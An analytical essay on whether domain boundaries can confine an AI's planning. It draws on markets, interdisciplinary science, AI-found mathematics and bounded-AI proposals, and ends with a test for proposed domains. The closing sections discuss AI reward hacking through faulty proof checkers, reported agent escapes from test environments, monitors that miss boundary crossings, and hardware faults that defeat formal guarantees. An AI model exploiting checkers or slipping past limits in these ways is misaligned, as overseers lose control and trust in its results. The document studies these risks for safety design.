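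The increase alone is therefore at least 4 per cent of that market. If the interest-rate elasticities added up to 1, it would raise a rate of 5 per cent to about 5.2 per cent. An effect that small is hard to separate from the effects of other causes. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says only that AI investment "may be contributing" to higher inflation-adjusted interest rates worldwide. It attributes the rise in UK government borrowing costs mainly to higher expected central bank rates, which it traces to energy prices and resilient growth. AI investment supported that growth worldwide, so some of its effect on borrowing costs may be included in the effect of growth.

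The Bank is more worried about connections that matter only in a crisis. In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value, and other markets hardly reacted. But the Bank warns that a more severe fall could force investors to sell government bonds to cover their losses. It also estimates that the largest cloud companies have more than $4 trillion of debts and other commitments, which could come under strain if expected AI revenue fell.

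### Many copies of one buyer

A firm's shocks do not average out just because it has many branches. Gabaix points out that if Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, the new ones are subject to the same company-wide shocks, so the company's growth is as variable as before. The same reasoning applies to copies of an AI system that make the same decisions.

Suppose 200 firms each buy 0.1 per cent of a good, and each month every firm either doubles its purchases or stops buying, with equal chances. If they decide independently, their total demand typically shifts by about 1.4 per cent of the market, because most of the changes cancel. If all 200 follow the same advice from one AI system, demand shifts by 20 per cent, as it would if one firm made all their purchases. Even with a correlation of only 0.1 between their decisions, the typical shift is about 6.5 per cent, and splitting the same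 purchases among thousands of firms would hardly reduce it.

In financial markets, many actors with similar strategies can already behave a little like one large actor. The Bank of England notes that hedge funds with similar strategies use borrowed money to hold large positions in many countries' government bonds. When the funds cut their borrowing, they contributed to the rise in French borrowing costs. The Bank also warns that AI is connecting financial firms through common technologies and providers. A trading system that is harmless when one small customer uses it could therefore move prices if a million customers used it, even if each copy correctly treated its own trades as too small to matter.

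Size also affects whether a planner gains by acting outside its own market. Suppose a new mill would lower the price of flour by 10 per cent and cost its sponsor $10 million a year. The bakery that buys $1 million of flour a year would save $100,000, so it has no reason to pay for the mill. The buyer with a fifth of the market would save $20 million, so it has a reason to pay. The same market can therefore be a boundary for the bakery's planning but not for the large buyer's. Cooperating copies of a small planner can match the large buyer, since 200 such bakeries would together save $20 million. A small planner may also find couplings whose effect does not depend on its budget, just as a single neutron can start a chain reaction once someone has gathered enough uranium.

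## What do discoveries that cross fields show?

Researchers can look for answers inside their own field or bring in something from another. Citation maps show that most of them stay inside their field, but not whether those who draw on other fields do better.

### Unusual combinations

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) examined which journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals, they counted how often papers published in the same year cited the two together. They compared this count with the count after a computer had shuffled the citations at random, leaving every paper with as many as before. In 1980, for example, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* alongside *Experientia* far more often than chance would predict, and alongside *Life Sciences* far less often.

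Uzzi and colleagues then sorted the papers by whether a paper's typical pair was more or less conventional than the median paper's, and by whether at least a tenth of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited after eight years.

| Typical pair | At least a tenth of pairs rarer than chance | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers | Share of all hits |
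|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conventional | Yes | 7% | 9.1 | 12% |
| Very conventional | No | 44% | 5.8 | 51% |
| Less conventional | Yes | about 25% | 5.3 | about 26% |
| Less conventional | No | about 25% | 2.1 | about 10% |

Conventional papers with a few unusual pairs of references are the most likely to become hits, but they are rare and account for only about one hit in eight. About 60 per cent of hits come from papers with few or no unusual pairs.

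Interdisciplinary combinations are also not always unusual. In the 1990s, only 40 per cent of journal pairs from different disciplines occurred less often than expected by chance. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* gives the example of solid-state physics, which has overlapped with chemistry and engineering for so long that combining them is no longer new.

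### Outsiders

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, measured novelty with a model that predicts which keywords, and which cited journals, will appear together in next year's papers. A paper is surprising if the model gave its combination of keywords or journals a low probability. The model favours combinations that are popular and close to earlier ones. Given one real combination of biomedical keywords and one random one, it rates the real one as more likely about 98 per cent of the time, so most research stays near what came before.

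They applied this to about 10 million biomedical papers, 149,000 physics papers and 2.4 million patents, and counted the 10 per cent most cited in each year as hits. Biomedical papers with the most surprising mix of journals were four times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Those with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely, and those that were extreme in both were about five times as likely.

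Shi and Evans also asked where the surprises came from. Scientists with varied careers and teams with varied members did somewhat better. The strongest predictor was an "expedition", their term for people from one field publishing for the audience of a distant one. The most surprising expeditions in biomedicine were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. In patents, where inventors routinely cross between technologies, expeditions made no significant difference.

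Prizes give a different picture from citations. Papers that won Nobel prizes had surprising keywords but a less surprising mix of journals than average. Shi and Evans think this is because disciplines hand out the awards and undervalue work that crosses their borders. It could also mean that much of the best work stays within one field. Whether top performers leave their field therefore depends partly on who chooses the top performers.

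Reference lists are an imperfect record of where ideas come from. Uzzi and colleagues themselves mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in traditional geometry, although his new calculus had helped him find them. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, recount interviews in which researchers traced their landmark papers to practical problems and talks with colleagues rather than to the works they cited. Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans reproduced Uzzi's result in 2014 but, according to *International Research Collaboration* (2018), found that it varied with discipline. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) reports their objection that pairing journals ignores differences between fields and between journals.

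Bornmann and colleagues tested two novelty scores against the judgement of biomedical experts, who had tagged papers on a recommendation service. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher on a revised version of Uzzi's measure received about 7 per cent more "new finding" tags. The other score mostly did not match the experts' tags. The link between unusual references and new ideas therefore seems real but weak.

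### What crossing costs

The economist Benjamin Jones, one of Uzzi's co-authors, had earlier described a "burden of knowledge", in which newcomers must study for longer or specialise more narrowly as knowledge accumulates. In US patent records, he found that inventors were starting later, specialising more and working in larger teams. Teams can share this burden, and Uzzi and colleagues found that papers with three or more authors were 38 per cent more likely than single-author papers to include unusual pairs.

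People who change fields on their own are often at a disadvantage. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications for doctorates at one large US university, 38.5 per cent of them from people changing field. After allowing for grades and other differences, the average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 5.3 per cent, or 0.8 percentage points. Those who enrolled were 10.7 per cent less likely to graduate than other students. They published about as much, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to be among the most cited.

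Xiang and colleagues also cite research by Hill and colleagues, which found that established scientists publish less successfully and receive fewer citations when they move away from their earlier topics. An evaluator of that research (2025) objected that it measured distance by journals instead of fields and did not sufficiently explore the benefits of moving. *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists with their own past and found the opposite, that those who changed direction most tended to have the largest gains in citations per paper. Scientists whose early work attracted little notice have more reason to move and more room to improve, which may explain some of that gain.

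### Failures that nobody counts

Studies of published papers leave out projects that were never published. Suppose researchers start 1,000 projects inside their own field and publish 600, of which 10 per cent become hits. They also start 1,000 expeditions into other fields and publish 100, of which 35 per cent become hits. Among published papers, expeditions are 3.5 times as likely to be hits, but the ordinary projects produced 60 hits and the expeditions 35. At these hit rates, expeditions produce fewer hits per project started if they are published less than about 29 per cent as often as ordinary projects. Shi and Evans acknowledge that they could examine only papers that had passed peer review, and they expect that the scepticism novel work faces in review explains much of its later success.

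The best-known search for missed connections shows the same problem. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, was reading about Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. *EpiphaNet* reports that he found a few reports of unusually thick blood in these patients. A separate group of articles, which did not mention Raynaud's, showed that fish oil thins blood. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small controlled trial later found that it delayed attacks in patients with no other underlying disease. He linked magnesium to migraine in a similar way. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* reports that he called such links "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning published facts that nobody has combined because the people who know them work in different fields.

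These successes show little about how often the method works. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked every possible indirect link to each disease by the number of intermediate concepts. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's, and magnesium came 166th for migraine. A second ranking method put them lower, at 1,512th and 458th. Swanson did not work down a list like this, but a researcher who did would have had to consider more than a thousand other candidates before reaching fish oil. Some of those may be useful too, but most have never had a trial, so nobody knows the success rate.

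### Mathematics without a specialism

An AI model trained on the literature of every field is not limited by Jones's burden of knowledge in the way a person is, so the mathematics that AI produced in 2026 gives some idea of what happens when specialisation matters less.

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid of the right size gives n raised to a power slightly above 1, but that power falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the power above 1 by a fixed amount. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found arrangements that do. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. In the simplified version, the power exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸,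 but any fixed excess disproves the conjecture.

The grid works because some whole numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. The squared distance from the origin to the grid point (a, b) is a² + b². Since 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, 16 grid points lie at the same distance from the origin, and shrinking the grid by the right factor turns that distance into 1. The proof replaces the grid with an endless sequence of richer, ever larger number systems called number fields. A fixed prime number splits into more and more factors along the sequence, which creates a great many numbers of size 1. A construction called a class field tower stops the points from becoming too sparse. The proof then projects the points onto the plane.

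According to Alon and colleagues, these tools come from algebraic number theory and were already in the literature. Researchers had used such towers to design codes and pack spheres, but people working on the unit distance problem had mostly overlooked them. Thomas Bloom lists four things a mathematician would have needed: serious time spent on the problem, a serious attempt to disprove what Erdős believed, faith in generalising the grid to other number fields, and enough knowledge of class field theory to finish. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four.

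Jacob Tsimerman had come close. He had tried to build a counterexample from number fields and had thought of letting them grow, but considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Will Sawin explains that with any single number field, the method gives the same bound as the original grid, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise could have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Daniel Litt concludes that incentives to specialise may have deprived mathematics of some good work.

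*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second AI system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that later arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's proof after working on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's result was a lucky accident. However, the researchers chose a problem that they already knew an AI could solve, so it is not a fair sample. Wood similarly points out that looking only at the original result leaves out all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

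Other AI results have relied on tools from inside the field, even though the AI had access to every field. OpenAI's September proof about fluids extended the kind of layered construction that two specialists, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed.

Once someone has found a connection between fields, other people can easily use it. Smithsonian magazine reports that Sawin soon used the same approach to improve on the AI's construction. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues also used similar number theory to settle another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture, which concerns how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have.

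### Shared methods and coupled systems

A method can work in two fields even when the things they study don't affect each other. The standard equation for the price of a stock option can be rewritten as the equation for heat flow, so traders can use mathematics that physicists developed for warm objects, but warming a room doesn't change the price of an option. Number fields and points in the plane can't affect each other at all, and the theorem carried over from one to the other because the same arithmetic describes both.

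Swanson's discovery is different, because what people eat does change the blood in their fingers. That coupling existed in patients' bodies even while the two groups of researchers did not read each other's work. Whether two fields cite each other is therefore weak evidence of whether the systems they study are coupled.

This matters for a planner because it can read outside a field without acting outside it. A system that could read only geometers' papers would probably have missed the counterexample. One that reads everything can find a better plan while still acting only inside its own domain, for example by writing down a different arrangement of points. Other knowledge is harder to get by reading. Swanson could propose fish oil by reading in a library, but finding out whether it worked took patients, doctors and several weeks of treatment.

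## Could such boundaries confine an AI's planning?

A planner can read about every field and still act in only one, so a proposal to confine an AI to a domain has to specify what it confines. People often confuse three things: a domain that is weakly coupled to the rest of the world, an AI that knows only that domain, and an AI whose goal concerns only that domain.

An AI's goals, knowledge and actions can each be confined to a domain without the others being confined. The occupant of the cold room cares about one room, but the best plan for warming it involves opening the door to the next. Thompson's evolutionary algorithm had no knowledge of electromagnetism, yet its circuit used couplings that engineers ignore. A translation program needs knowledge of sport, law and chemistry to translate well, but it only turns one piece of text into another. A weakly coupled domain also confines a planner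 only if the planner's goal lies inside it. Number theory has little effect on the price of copper, but an AI whose goal is to make money has no reason to stick to number theory.

### Proposals for bounded systems

Drexler uses the translation program to argue that a safe system need not be ignorant, as long as its task is bounded. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with a wide range of goals will try to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this holds for goals that reach indefinitely far into the future, but that a service that delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times" would do its job worse if it spent effort on gathering power. He adds that the organisations using such services might still pursue power.

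Researchers at MIRI had worried that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that no single system needs to do the whole job. One system could model cells, another could run experiments in a particular laboratory, and others could compare research proposals, while people keep the oversight that the law already requires.

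He also draws the opposite conclusion about strong search, arguing that optimizing a system for a task makes it more focused because anything it does off the task wastes time and computing power. That argument applies to wasted effort, but not to steps outside the domain that raise the score. Thompson's search, for example, kept its stray couplings because they helped.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to stop people from combining autonomy, generality and high capability in one system. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* (2025), he counts AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person, among the least problematic systems because it is capable but narrow and easy to control. Systems with two of the three properties would need much more careful management. Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer without the most powerful systems and calls this "a real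 cost". His argument depends on people limiting what systems can do and proving that the limits hold, not on domains being separate in the world.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, is the proposal that comes closest to relying on separate domains. It describes systems whose effects may be large but stay inside a chosen domain. The domain's boundary may already exist, or people may have to build it. The post places such systems in a "Goldilocks Zone", where they would be capable enough to bring much of the benefit of superintelligence but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

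One example in the post is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs. It has to understand the scientific literature and design experiments on cells, and somebody else checks each experiment before it runs. It must not be good at persuading people or have the computing skills to copy itself elsewhere. The post admits that in many fields, including medical research, useful skills are hard to separate from harmful ones, and it asks whether the zone exists at all.

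*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues for specialized AI on the basis of performance. It cites a theorem that no single learning method works best for every problem, and evidence that training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them. It concludes that a single AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either job. But the system it favors could quickly learn to outdo people at any human task, and it expects such systems to plan with models of the world. Such a system's boundaries are the skills it has not learned yet, so they might not last long.

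### Objections from science and medicine

Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen think that hard science, such as curing cancer, requires more than bounded tasks. They make this case in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training Powerful AI* (2024), which they wrote while at MIRI but which presents their own views. Nobody knows the steps for a project that large, so people can only describe to an AI the outcome they want.

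The obstacles an AI meets in pursuing a goal are varied and hard to predict. Someone who designs a fusion rocket may have to test the steel and then renegotiate with the supplier or find another one. Someone who writes very fast code may have to track down a hardware fault. An AI cannot store an answer to every such problem in advance, so it has to recognise which actions lead towards the goal and make new plans when old ones fail. On one definition, a goal is an outcome goal if, once an observer knows how the world ended up, knowing which actions led there adds almost no information about whether the AI succeeded. A plan that passes through another domain can therefore achieve such a goal as well as one that stays within the original domain.

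Barnett and Gillen also expect simple rules to fail under optimization pressure. A ban on false statements, for instance, still lets an AI mislead people with carefully chosen true ones. They do not claim that constraints are impossible, and they accept that AI can safely do useful work that is easier, such as writing fairly simple programs.

Drexler could reply that his separate systems would meet the same obstacles and pass them to each other. The dispute is then about who connects the pieces, because an AI that does so is planning over the whole outcome, while people would limit the speed. Barnett and Gillen are concerned with AI that makes research about 30 times faster, which leaves people roughly 3 per cent of the original work. If people keep a tenth of the work and do it no faster than before, the project can run at most ten times as fast. Someone satisfied with a tenfold gain can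 therefore accept Drexler's arrangement, but someone racing a competitor may not be willing to.

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (September 2025) applies a similar worry to knowledge. It describes a hypothetical scheme in which a weak AI extracts only the medical facts from research papers and writes them in a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a stronger AI on those facts alone. The papers themselves would be unsuitable because they mention the wider world and reveal a lot about the people who wrote them.

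The note argues that this would only delay the danger, because "The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world." An AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually start to reason about that world. For example, researchers compare drugs with placebos because patients' expectations affect how they feel, so even a bare list of trial results contains some psychology. But inferring that people have expectations takes much less understanding than manipulating a particular person, and the note concedes that developers might improve such an AI somewhat, perhaps enough to find cures for cancer, before the first warning signs appear.

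### What both sides accept

The two sides have similar lists of dangerous knowledge. MIRI expects an AI to become dangerous sooner if it learns programming, AI research, human psychology or game theory, which studies how opponents reason about each other. Mateusz's laboratory assistant has to work without knowledge of persuasion and some kinds of computer engineering. The post also describes a scheme like MIRI's, in which developers train a scientist AI on texts translated into Sumerian, and a weaker system translates back only what concerns medical research. Drexler also thinks broad knowledge combined with an open-ended goal, such as unlimited profit, could be extremely dangerous.

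They disagree more about people. MIRI's plan works only if the developers stop at the first warning sign, instead of training the system until the sign disappears. MIRI says it could count on one or two hands the people it would trust to do this, and it actually advises shutting such projects down. Mateusz notes a related weakness of AI that only gives advice. Autonomous systems are often more useful, so whoever controls the system has a reason to bend the rules. A boundary that is secure in the laboratory may therefore not last once customers ask for more.

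### Narrow skills that need broad training

An AI that knows only one domain may also be hard to build. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small neural networks on an artificial task made of simple and compound skills. Each input was a string of 68 zeros and ones. The first four digits were switches, each standing for a hidden group of four among the other 64 digits. The network had to tell whether the switched-on groups together contained an odd or even number of ones. The answer depended on four digits when one switch was on and on 16 when all four were on.

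None of the 40 networks trained on the 16-digit task alone learned it within two billion examples. Of 40 networks trained on a mixture that also included the four-digit tasks, 27 learned the 16-digit task, typically within 200 million examples.

The easy tasks help so much because each has far fewer possibilities to search. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, and a network that has found 15 of the right ones still does no better than guessing. There are only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Like the clicks on Simon's safe, the easy tasks let the network find one part of the solution at a time. Once it can handle each group, it only has to combine four results.

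Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a wide range of text. Their result shows that some narrow skills need broader training, but not how common such skills are. If curing diseases depends on skills that people learn outside medicine, such as careful reasoning or programming, developers may be unable to train a strong medical AI without teaching it those skills too.

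The other way to get a narrow system is to start with a broad one and remove what it does not need. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated compound skills, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one of them. In many networks, a little further training brought back some of the other skill, because the two skills shared neurons. When they added a penalty that pushed each network to use fewer neurons, the unwanted skill stayed lost.

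They also cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, to specialise it in Python code. Once they had retrained the model, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. They found no neat division between Python neurons and others. But cutting down the general model took much less data than training a small specialist from scratch. Trimming a general model may therefore be the way to make a specialist with the least data. They did not test what else the smaller model could still do, so developers who use this method cannot assume that the model has forgotten everything else.

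### Specialists and generalists in protein design

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, is the usual example of a narrow system with great benefits. Mateusz cites it as proof that bounded AI can work, and the paper on specialisation as proof that concentrating on one domain gets good results.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models can also design proteins, using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five target proteins. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes in the first round of tests, but specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their targets, compared with 19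 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model.

On a computer benchmark for building a protein around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7 per cent of its designs, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), adds that the general models are weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, which is AlphaFold's task.

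Specialised models therefore still lead on some tasks, but a general model now competes with them on others without specialised training. This weakens the commercial case for narrow systems, since a company that already pays for a general model may see little reason to build a specialised one as well. It weakens Drexler's position less, because the general model in these tests had broad knowledge but only had to hand over designs, a job as bounded as AlphaFold's.

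### A test for a proposed domain

Whether a domain can confine a planner depends on the planner as well as the domain, so a practical test has to cover both.

- **Horizon.** How far ahead does the system count results, compared with how long outside influences take to matter?
- **Scale of action.** How large are the actions of all its copies together, compared with what they act on?
- **Optimization pressure.** How many plans does it compare, and has anyone checked plans that an equally strong search selected?
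- **Known gains from crossing.** How much better have people done by going outside the domain than by staying in it?

The last answer gives only a minimum for the gap between V_all and V_in, because a stronger search may find gains that people have missed. A field's history of cheating is useful evidence about this gap, since people cheat where crossing a boundary benefits them. A lack of past cheating is weaker evidence that the gap is small if the AI searches much harder than people ever have.

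| | Proving a theorem | Designing a protein | Trading a commodity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Until a program accepts the proof | Weeks, until the laboratory reports | Open-ended, as profits can fund more trades |
| Scale of action | One file | A few hundred sequences | From one contract to a large share of the market |
| Optimization pressure | Very high, as checking is cheap | High on a computer, low in the laboratory | High, with rivals searching too |
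| Known gains from crossing | None if an honest proof is within reach | More tests, easier targets | Control of supply, inside information, influence over rules |

Theorem proving comes closest to passing. Suppose a system earns one point for each proof that a checking program accepts, and it can honestly prove 60 of 100 statements. For those 60, V_in already equals V_all, because one point is the maximum. For the other 40, V_in is zero, and the system could earn a point each time by exploiting a fault in the checking program. Its developers should therefore expect trouble with those 40, as with the programming problems that models could solve only by cheating. Running every proof through a second, independently written checker would remove most of the gain from exploiting such a fault.

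A broader goal also widens the domain. Barnett and Gillen point out that a mathematical AI has to explain very complicated results to people. If a system is rewarded for convincing mathematicians rather than satisfying a program, it has a reason to learn what mathematicians find convincing.

In protein design, whether a planner has reason to look beyond the domain depends on how people word the goal. At OpenAI's success rate, testing 644 designs instead of 322 would give about 70 proteins that bind instead of 35. A planner that wants as many binding proteins as possible therefore gains as much from doubling the laboratory's budget as from doubling its own success rate, and people decide the budget. Scoring the share of designs that succeed removes the incentive to seek a larger budget, but a system free to choose its targets might then do better by picking easy ones. IL-17A accounted for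 18 of the 35 successes and TrkA for only one. If people fix the targets and score each design separately, the planner can't raise its score by either method.

Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine. A goal such as "an approved treatment for this disease" involves patients, regulators and factories, so the argument from hard science applies in full.

Commodity trading fails the test unless the trader is small. In January 2001, during a power shortage in California, a trader at Enron asked the operator of a power plant in Las Vegas to take it offline. If shutting down 1 per cent of supply raises the price by 4 per cent, it earns $40,000 for someone who holds $1 million of contracts and $40 million for someone who holds $1 billion. This coupling takes effect within hours, so a short planning horizon would not have helped.

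### Natural and built boundaries

A natural boundary can confine planning without restraining the planner, because the planner gains nothing by crossing it. If an honest proof earns full credit, for example, a system has no reason to look for faults in the proof checker, whether or not it could find them. With a built boundary, such as a limit on the system's actions, the planner could still gain by crossing, so a strong planner has a reason to look for a way through. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had escaped their test environments.

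Aguirre wants each built boundary to come with a probability that it fails and a reason to believe that figure. The acceptable probability depends on how often people use the system. A limit that fails once in a million tasks fails about ten times a day in a system that does ten million tasks daily. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs about programs can bring the probability close to zero. Such proofs can rule out many failures, but they usually assume that the hardware works as its designers describe. That assumption is itself a boundary, and the proofs don't cover failures that violate it. In 2014 researchers showed that a program can change data it has no permission to touch by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of a memory chip.

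Short planning horizons remove the gain from exploiting slow couplings between domains, such as building a mill to lower the price of flour, but not from exploiting fast ones, such as the shutdown in Las Vegas. Penalties for crossing a boundary have no effect on crossings that the monitor misses.

Drexler proposes scoring an AI's plans in a way that removes the gain from pressuring people to accept them. Suppose an AI adviser has two plans for a client. Plan A would earn the client $10,000, and the client has a 50 per cent chance of accepting it. Plan B would earn $6,000 and has a 95 per cent chance. If developers score the adviser on what the client ends up earning, plan A is worth $5,000 on average and plan B $5,700, but the adviser could score higher still by pressuring the client into accepting plan A. If developers instead score each plan on what it would earn if the client accepted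 it, plan A scores higher and pressure adds nothing. Drexler concedes that competition may undo this, since companies with more persuasive advice may win more customers.

Nobody maintains natural boundaries, and they can disappear as the planner's horizon, scale or optimization pressure grows. Developers can sometimes impose a limit that keeps a planner within the range where the natural boundary still holds. Suppose it costs $5 million to arrange a shutdown that raises the price of power by 4 per cent. An AI trader limited to $100 million of contracts would gain only $4 million, so the shutdown would not be worth arranging. Ten copies, each within the limit, would together gain $40 million. The limit therefore has to apply to all the copies together, and to any other traders that might share the cost.
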